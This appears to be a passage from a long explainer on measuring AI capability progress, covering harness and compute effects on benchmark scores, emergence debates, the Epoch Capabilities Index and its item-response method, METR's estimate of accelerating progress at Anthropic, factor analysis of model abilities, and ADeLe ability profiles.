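### Harness, prompt and computing limits

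The harness can have as large an effect as the effort setting. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI ran the same models in different harnesses on a software-repair test. Changing the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A company that improves its harness along with its model can therefore report a gain that customers who use their own harness won't get.

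The company hosting a model can affect its score too. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability at these providers as the largest source of errors in testing. Prompt wording can also change a score by several points, as it did on MMLU.

Time, memory and token limits penalise some ways of working more than others. On one of Terminal-Bench's statistical tasks, some models start by installing a large set of standard tools, while others write the calculation from scratch. When memory is tight, the installation crashes before the models that chose it have written any of the solution. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured such effects by running the same Claude model in the same harness with six settings for computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

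Giving the model up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, and scores changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, the model could use methods that had been impossible before. On another software test, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such tests unless the set-ups are known to match.

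Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set limits that leading models rarely reach, including eight hours per task. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached them. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A stricter token limit would probably widen the gap between their scores without any change in either model.

Scores from different versions of a test aren't comparable. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points, though the order of the 19 systems tested barely changed. Someone who compared an old model's score on the faulty version with a new model's score on the repaired one could mistake the effect of the repairs for progress.

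Test conditions matter less when a model only has to answer questions. Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores closely matched its independent results.

### Small gains per step, large gains per task

The same improvement can look small or large depending on the scoring rule, because small error rates compound over a long task. If a task has 20 independent steps and the model must get every one right, a model with 95% accuracy per step succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and one with 99% accuracy succeeds about 82% of the time. The gain is 4 points if the test gives credit for each step, but 46 points if it counts only finished tasks.

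Lower down the scale, the same 4-point gain per step has a much smaller effect.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 83% | 2% |
| 87% | 6% |
| 91% | 15% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A series of models that improves steadily will therefore seem to make little progress for a while and then improve suddenly. Real steps aren't fully independent, because a model may correct a mistake, or one early mistake may cause several others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only a small share of tokens is critical to the result. If so, compounding the error rate over every token exaggerates the decline.

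### Are sudden jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring rule. If a model must produce L tokens and gets each right with probability p, its chance of a perfect answer is about p^L, which can rise sharply even when p improves smoothly.

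Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on arithmetic. When only a perfect answer counted, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they rescored the same answers by how many digits needed correcting, performance improved gradually with size. They also generated more test problems and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the task were sometimes right. A test with 100 questions can't reliably distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero.

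Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect. On a question with two options, a model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right answer from 30% to 49%, but gets full credit at 51%. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the jumps other researchers had identified appeared under multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. The jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues examined in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under a score based on the probabilities themselves.

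The main argument against partial credit is that users need the whole answer to be right. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gave the example of 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but giving it partial credit does little to measure whether a model can add. The same applies to a program that doesn't run or a payment to the wrong account. Wei accepted that a smoother measure would be valuable if it could predict when a model will start getting whole answers right, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

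Critics also dispute that a different scoring rule removes every jump. Wei shows a jump that remains when the measure is loss, in the task of writing words in phonetic symbols. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a model can improve its probability-based score without getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random choices and finds that the results still fall into separate clusters under a continuous measure, so scoring can't be the only cause of those differences.

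The two sides are partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a jump in finished tasks is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model, while Wei is right that the jump can still matter to users. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose jump height increases gradually with training while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. For many real tasks, however, nobody knows beforehand what the steps are or how reliable each must be, so even when improvement is smooth, we can't tell which tasks the next model will be able to finish.

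## Can results from many tests be put on one scale that lasts?

Most tests saturate within a few years, so no single one can show how far models have come from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Testers therefore combine many tests. They can average the scores or use them to jointly estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty. An average is easier to understand, but the series of averages has to start again whenever the tests change.

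### The Intelligence Index and its new versions

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the weighted average from October 2026, gives a quarter of the weight to each of four fields:

- Office work: AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%) and GDP.pdf (5%)
- Coding: FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%)
- Science: Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) and the hard subset of CritPt v2 (10%)
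- General ability: AA-Omniscience v1.1 (15%) and HLE-Diamond (10%)

A ten-point gain on FrontierCode therefore adds 1.5 points to the index, and a ten-point gain on GDP.pdf adds half a point. The index rises by the same amount whether the ten points came from easy tasks or from tasks that no model had solved before.

To leave room for higher scores, Artificial Analysis removed three tests from the previous version, added two and upgraded three. The physics test CritPt lost 30 of its 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. Changes like these lower scores without any model getting worse. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 points in OpenAI's launch table in September and 57 on version 5.

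The gaps between models also change between versions. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, or will be able to) was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and is 12 points behind on version 5. Plotting both figures on one graph would make it look as if open models had suddenly fallen far behind, when most of the change probably came from the tests. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings also grew, from 20 points to 29.

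Running all the old models on the new tests would only partly solve this. Developers withdraw old models, and those that remain may all score close to zero on tests designed for newer models, which hides the differences between the old ones.

Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, with version 5. It is meant to track capability over time on one continuous scale. The company's *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability across the company's tests, made using item response theory. This method comes from human testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. The company uses the Progress Index for questions that need a fixed level of ability, such as how the cost of reaching that level has changed.

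### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach, and its method is public. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start from a simple assumption. As a model becomes more capable, its score on a test stays near 0% while the test is too hard, then rises steadily, then levels off near 100% when the test is too easy. They describe this S-shaped curve with the formula

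expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the curve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The table shows the formula's expected scores for three models on two tests, both with α = 0.1.

| Capability of the model | Test of difficulty 140 | Test of difficulty 165 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 18% |
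| 160 | 88% | 38% |
| 170 | 95% | 62% |

Going from 160 to 170 raises the success rate by 7 percentage points on the easier test and by 24 on the harder one. But the odds of success rise by the same factor on both tests, about 2.7. The two ten-point steps in the first column are equal in this sense.

Tests also differ in how steeply scores rise with ability (α). Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) and about 35 on WeirdML (α = 0.08). The steeper test separates models of similar ability better, but over a much narrower range, so it soon becomes useless for stronger models.

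A computer estimates C, D and α from the scores. In Ho and colleagues' version, it starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1. It calculates each model's expected score on each test it took, compares these with the real scores, and adjusts all the values to minimize the squared errors plus a small penalty for extreme values. The fit doesn't use the models' release dates or the amount of computation used to train them.

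The table of scores can have many gaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. That is enough because the tests overlap. Suppose that two models, X and Z, have never taken the same test, but a third model, Y, has taken one test with each of them:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 73% | 27% |
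| Z | not tested | 50% |

If α is 0.1 on both tests, the easy test puts Y 10 points above X, and the hard test puts Z 10 points above Y. Z is therefore 20 points above X and would probably score about 88% on the easy test.

Epoch AI's published data contain a real chain of this kind. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, solved 54% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. GPT-4o mini solved 91% of them, but only 7% of the mock competition problems in OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5 solved 87% of the competition problems. GPT-4o mini therefore links Mistral 7B and GPT-5, which are too far apart for either test to compare them well.

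The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all expected scores unchanged. Doubling all of them and halving every α would also leave the scores unchanged. Epoch therefore has to fix two points on the scale, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The Celsius scale is fixed in the same way by the freezing and boiling points of water, and its zero is just as arbitrary. Because Epoch chose the values for these two models, they have no margin of error, and the margin for every other model describes its position relative to them.

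Epoch has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and test. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method produces better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets users compare two models directly. The index now covers 264 models and 59 tests (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*).

### How far apart are two generations?

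The table below uses Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, which use the older method of estimating uncertainty. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the errors in the two models' values are unrelated.

| Generations compared | Older model | Newer model | Gain | Rough 90% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 157.7 (155.6 to 159.8) | 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7) | 3.9 | 0.3 to 7.4 |
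| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 156.5 (154.6 to 158.4) | 158.7 (156.4 to 161.5) | 2.2 | −1.0 to 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 158.7 (156.4 to 161.5) | 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4) | 2.4 | −1.4 to 6.2 |

Even with dozens of tests combined, Epoch's data leave some doubt about whether GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5. The doubt is probably smaller than the last column suggests, because both models took many of the same hard tests. If Epoch has misjudged how hard those tests are, both scores are off in the same direction, and the gap between them changes less than the scores do. Gains over longer periods are clear. GPT-5.6 Sol is 11 points above GPT-5, which came out eleven months earlier, with an interval of about 9 to 14.

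A gain of 3.9 points means little by itself, but readers can convert it into a test score or compare it with the gap between two familiar models. On a test where Claude Opus 4.8 would score 50%, the formula predicts that Opus 5 would score about 58% if scores rise with capability as slowly as they do on WeirdML, and 69% if they rise as quickly as they do on ARC-AGI. The gain is also about a sixth of the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison because many people have used both models.

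A model's ECI can be converted back into a score on a particular test only approximately. In the older data behind Epoch's examples, three models had ECI values within 0.02 points of each other, but on OTIS Mock AIME, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%, o3-mini 64%, and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking 40%. The formula gives each model a single level of ability, although a model can be better at mathematics than at other things.

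### Trends and forecasts

A lasting scale can show how fast models are improving as well as how far apart two models are. Epoch finds that the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. At the faster rate, the 3.9-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 equals a little over three months of progress.

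The trend has also given at least one reasonable forecast. Epoch's line, fitted to leading models released up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for early September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra came out that week, and Lee later scored it at 166 in a comparison for Epoch. This is only mild support for the line, because the interval would also have included a much stronger or weaker model.

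Ho and colleagues used their scale to separate two causes of progress. A developer can make a model more capable by spending more computation on training or by using the same computation better. For models trained in the same way, they assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where F is the amount of training computation, k is how much extra computation helps, and b reflects the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models and then measured how quickly b rose among leading models. The result was that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The estimate is very uncertain, because the different Llama families gave anything from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

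They also tested whether the scale could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On real data, it estimated that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before.

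With a false-alarm rate that high, an apparent acceleration needs support from other evidence. Epoch AI later compared four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including ECI and METR's time horizon, apparently because of reasoning models. This agreement is reassuring but isn't fully independent confirmation, because people write new tests in response to what current models can and can't do, and the same habits of test design could affect several measures at once.

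### Is Anthropic's progress speeding up?

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, combined with Epoch's public data. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public tests, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used this index to assess whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and saw results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

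The interval does not cover all the uncertainty. When METR tried other reasonable ways to analyse the data, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

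Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Anthropic says it did so to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) still considers the central finding significant, but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work.

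The size of the acceleration also depends on when the analyst assumes it began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from spring 2026, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. If the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so one strong model largely determined the 67.4 figure.

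Anthropic's models may instead have made one large jump, after which their progress sped up more modestly. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fit the data quite well. But dprkay thinks METR's assessment rules out a jump with no later acceleration.

The cause is also disputed. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it says other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, offers another explanation. The rate of improvement on ECI roughly doubled once for OpenAI's models, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and once for Anthropic's, in late 2025. The later doubling might therefore be the effect of large-scale reasoning training,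 which Anthropic would have adopted after OpenAI did. If so, the measured speed would be the same, but there would be less reason to expect the acceleration to continue.

The exact figure matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at doubled progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as applying when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Her view would be much harder to defend if the estimate were 1.4.

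### Are equal steps really equal?

A common objection to all such graphs is that capability has no good vertical axis. Researchers can rank models by their scores, but the ranking doesn't establish that the difference between 150 and 160 is the same size as the difference between 160 and 170.

A little algebra supports the objection. Let A = e^(C/10) and B = e^(D/10). For a test with α = 0.1, the ECI formula then becomes

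expected score = A ÷ (A + B).

The new formula gives the same expected scores as the old one, and a similar change works for tests with any other steepness. But the distances between models are different. If a model with an ECI of 150 has an A of 1, the models at 160 and 170 have values of about 2.7 and 7.4. The two steps are equal on the ECI scale, but on the new scale the second is 2.7 times as large as the first. Benchmark scores can't determine which scale is right, because both scales fit every score equally well.

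The choice of scale also affects claims about how fast models are improving. A series of models that gains 14 ECI points every year improves steadily on Epoch's scale, but its value of A grows about fourfold each year, so its progress accelerates on the new scale.

A sharp bend in the trend is better evidence than a gradual curve, because smoothly stretching the scale changes the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. But METR compared average slopes over a year or more on each side of the bend, and stretching the scale can change the ratio between those. Its estimate of 1.9 therefore depends partly on the use of the ECI scale.

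Epoch AI accepts part of this objection. It says that a 10-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to ECI. It also says that a single score is meaningful only in comparison with another model's. One defence of Epoch's spacing is that equal steps have a definite meaning, because they multiply the odds of success on any given test by equal factors. Another is that the scale lines up fairly well with METR's time horizon, which has a natural unit. When ECI launched, about 5 points went with a doubling of that time horizon. Neither defence proves that equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence, so "4 points higher on ECI" is a safer description than "4 points smarter".

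### Scores that change after the fact

Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models or tests, so a model's value may shift even if its own results haven't changed. The next table compares an earlier fit, based on 147 models and 39 tests, with the September 2026 fit.

| Model | Earlier fit | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 |
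| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 |

Most of these changes are small, but Kimi K2 rose by nearly 6 points and overtook GPT-4.5. Some of its rise may come from new test results for Kimi K2 itself. If a reader compares one model's value from an old article with another's from the current website, the gap could be wrong by more than a typical difference between generations. The 5-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 161 in the September data and GPT-6 Astra's 166 in Lee's later comparison could be wrong for the same reason.

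Still, refitting causes less trouble than a new version of a weighted average. Epoch recalculates the values of old models along with those of new ones, so every model, even one that nobody can run any more, has a value on the latest scale. A comparison is sound as long as both values come from the same fit.

The fit also involves technical choices that few readers would notice. For instance, the formula reaches 100% only for a model of infinite capability, so Epoch treats a score of 100% as 99.9%. On a test with α = 0.1, a score of 99.9% taken alone would put the model 69 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% would put it 46 points above. A model's other scores keep the estimate from moving that far, but the choice of cut-off still matters (Tim H, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, November 2026).

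### Who chooses the tests

A fitted scale has no fixed weights, but the choice of tests still affects the result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one test into two similar halves and entering both would make it count roughly twice, even though no model had answered any new questions. They also say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch itself now runs 13 of the tests in the index, and six of those are mathematics tests, counting old and new versions separately.

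Anthropic's version uses a different mixture of tests, which may explain why the two indices sometimes show different speeds of progress. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. A company whose models improve mainly at coding would then seem to speed up more on Anthropic's index than on Epoch's, though both would be right about the tests they include.

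Developers also influence the inputs, because some of Epoch's scores come from the companies' own reports, and a company may publish only the tests on which its model did well. Epoch replies that it also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report scores good or bad. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The harness may also differ between models when scores come from outside sources.

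Training for the tests is harder to correct. If a developer prepares a model for many of the benchmarks in the index, its scores on them rise together, and the fit counts this as greater general capability. Epoch acknowledges that it may overestimate some models as a result. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the leading closed ones than their ECI values suggest.

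### Too few hard tests at the top

Epoch needs tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for a strong model to place it precisely. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The expected score on ARC-AGI rises steeply with ECI and passes 90% at an ECI of about 156, which the leading models exceeded in the first half of 2026. The expected score on WeirdML rises more gradually, and the test remains useful up to an ECI of about 173.

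New tests can have the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues found that when nearly every model scores close to zero, the fit tends to overestimate the test's difficulty, because the data come only from the flat bottom of the curve. The first model to score well can then look more capable than it is, until other models take the test and the estimated difficulty falls.

The published intervals get wider towards the top of the scale. In September 2026, GPT-5.2's was 3.4 points wide, GPT-5.5's was 5.0 and Claude Fable 5's was 6.4. Part of the increase comes from the growing distance to the anchor at 150. Intervals also widen towards the bottom of the scale for the same reason, and the one for LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, is almost 20 points wide. A shortage of suitable tests would also widen the intervals.

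Epoch addresses this by continuing to add tests that models have not yet saturated. The scale has no maximum, so it can keep extending as long as people write harder tests and enough models take both the old and the new ones. Anthropic's version is also short of unsaturated tests, and METR lists the growing saturation of the company's benchmarks among the limits of its estimate.

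## Is there one general ability to measure, or several?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single level of ability. That is reasonable only if a model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming, law and most other things. Putting a chess program and a translation program on one scale would be pointless, because neither can do the other's task. Researchers test how closely language models' abilities go together using factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study human intelligence.

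### How factor analysis works

Suppose 100 models take ten tests. If the models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the other nine, a single number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the 1,000 scores. Factor analysis estimates that number. In its simplest form, after the researcher has converted every test's scores to the same average and spread, it assumes that

score on test i = λᵢ × g + eᵢ.

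Here g is the model's position on the common factor. The test's loading, λᵢ, shows how closely results on the test follow that factor, and eᵢ is everything specific to the test, including luck. The square of the loading is the share of variation between models on that test that the factor explains, which is 81% for a loading of 0.9 and 25% for a loading of 0.5.

The loadings also predict the correlation between any two tests. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the measured correlation is clearly higher, the two tests have something else in common, and the researcher may need a second factor.

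### How much one factor explains

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues were the first to study language models this way. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, with scores they downloaded in March 2024. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues wanted to forecast how well stronger models would do. These three studies are now out of date because their models predate the reasoning models that arrived in September 2024. Two newer analyses are Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

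| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29, from 2020 to early 2023 | 27 tasks | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 from a public leaderboard | 12 tests | One general factor: 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 open models from 21 families | Standard benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K | First component: nearly 80%; first three: about 97% |
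| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | First component: about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156, with scores from Artificial Analysis | 10 benchmarks | One factor: 75% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Ruan and colleagues and Epoch AI used principal component analysis. Unlike factor analysis, a closely related method, it doesn't separate out the part of a score that is specific to one test.

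In Ilić and Gignac's study, the squares of the 12 tests' loadings on the general factor add up to 7.87. Dividing by 12 shows that the factor explains 65.6% of the variance in scores. In people, it usually explains only 40% to 50%. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. Nine of the 12 consisted of MMLU questions, none covered spatial ability, and many were far longer than tests for people, which reduces the effect of luck. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that using such similar tests may have inflated the factor.

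Burnell and colleagues found three moderately related abilities: comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next word of a text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at word prediction (−0.50), so a change that improves one ability may harm another. But with only 29 language models, their statistical model fitted the data poorly.

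The second component in Epoch AI's data is barely distinguishable from chance, but it can be interpreted. Models score highly on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". Similarly, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it in software engineering.

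### What the common factor could be

A large common factor doesn't prove that models have a single faculty of intelligence. Among children aged 4 to 16, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but the correlation almost disappears among ten-year-olds.

With language models, release date can have the same effect as age. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the later model would score higher on almost any test. The common factor is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 at most things, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than GPT-5.5.

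Size is another possible cause. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models trained in the same way, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Across Ilić and Gignac's models, general ability had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so size accounts for about 29% of the variation in it. Shared training data could also contribute. Developers start from much the same web text, and selecting it better can improve a model's performance in both law and chemistry.

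Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis posted online in 2026, tried to separate models' size from their ability. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as counting objects and detecting sarcasm. Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. Kearns then modelled the number of parameters as a cause of every ability, and assumed that scores followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. With these changes, three main factors replaced the dominant one, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The third covers tasks that require keeping track of many steps, and it appears mostly in the largest models.

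Adding size improved the balance between fit and simplicity on two standard criteria. Kearns also used the new model to predict scores on tasks left out of the fit. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.64).

Size explains part of the general factor but leaves a good deal unexplained, so Kearns goes further than the results allow in concluding that the factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. The S-shaped curve without the size term gives almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up mainly because of the curve. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

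What to expect from the next generation depends on why abilities have risen together. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs many unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Past scores would look much the same in both cases, but in the contingent case a company could spend a year improving its model's coding without improving its mathematics. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

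The number of factors also depends on which models are in the sample. The ADeLe Team, whose alternative to factor analysis is described below, points out that an ability shared by nearly all models, or missing from nearly all, causes no differences between them and so can't show up as a factor. A new generation of models can therefore add or remove a factor just by changing the sample. The team thinks changing samples and narrow sets of tests are the main reasons some researchers have found one factor and others two or three.

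### The same average, opposite profiles

When abilities don't rise together, an average can hide most of what has changed. Suppose that two models take tests in four fields:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law | Reading charts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Q | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 60% |

If a company replaced P with Q, the average would not change, even though the mathematics score fell by 60 points and the chart-reading score rose by 60.

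The average is also a poor guide to jobs that combine abilities. If a job requires one mathematical step and one chart-reading step, and the two succeed independently, P and Q each complete it 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3). A model that scored 60% in every field would complete it 36% of the time. Fitted scales have a similar problem. Epoch AI says a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

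A profile reports several abilities separately. Three recent proposals differ in how they choose the abilities and how they measure them.

### ADeLe: 18 scales of demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues choose the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it (ADeLe Team, *ADeLe v1.0*).

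A model's profile takes three steps:

1. GPT-4o rates how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Take the question of where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while she was away. It might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.
2. The model answers the questions. To measure one ability at a given level, the researchers use only questions whose other demands are no higher, so that a failure is more likely to be due to that ability.
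3. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the demand rises. The level at which it succeeds half the time is its ability on that scale.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average rank correlation 0.86).

Unlike an ECI value, an ability level doesn't change when someone adds other models to the data. It can also explain a failure. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail because its level on the second scale is too low (2 against a demand of 4), even though its average level (2.25) is well above the average demand (1.25).

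Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, from OpenAI's Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to o1, which answered 84%. The differences between them are still informative, though all 15 models are now outdated. Larger models mainly knew more. Reasoning models were clearly better at logic and mathematics, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability. Small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 shared these gains but had little knowledge. Such a model could get the same overall score as a larger one that knows more but reasons worse, so a single score could hide the difference between them.

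The ratings also help to predict individual answers. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, a statistical model that uses only the ratings gives the first a higher chance of success 88% of the time. On kinds of task the statistical model was not fitted to, the figure is still 85%, according to the ADeLe Team. This is better evidence for the ratings than for the profiles, because the statistical model learns directly from GPT-4o's past answers and doesn't use GPT-4o's 18 ability levels.

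Profiles now exist for 21 models, none of them Claude, and the best score above level 5 on every scale. No question in the set is rated above 5, so these levels are extrapolated from questions that the best models mostly answer correctly. The scales have no maximum, but the questions can still become too easy to tell the best models apart.

### Four abilities, with people on the same scales

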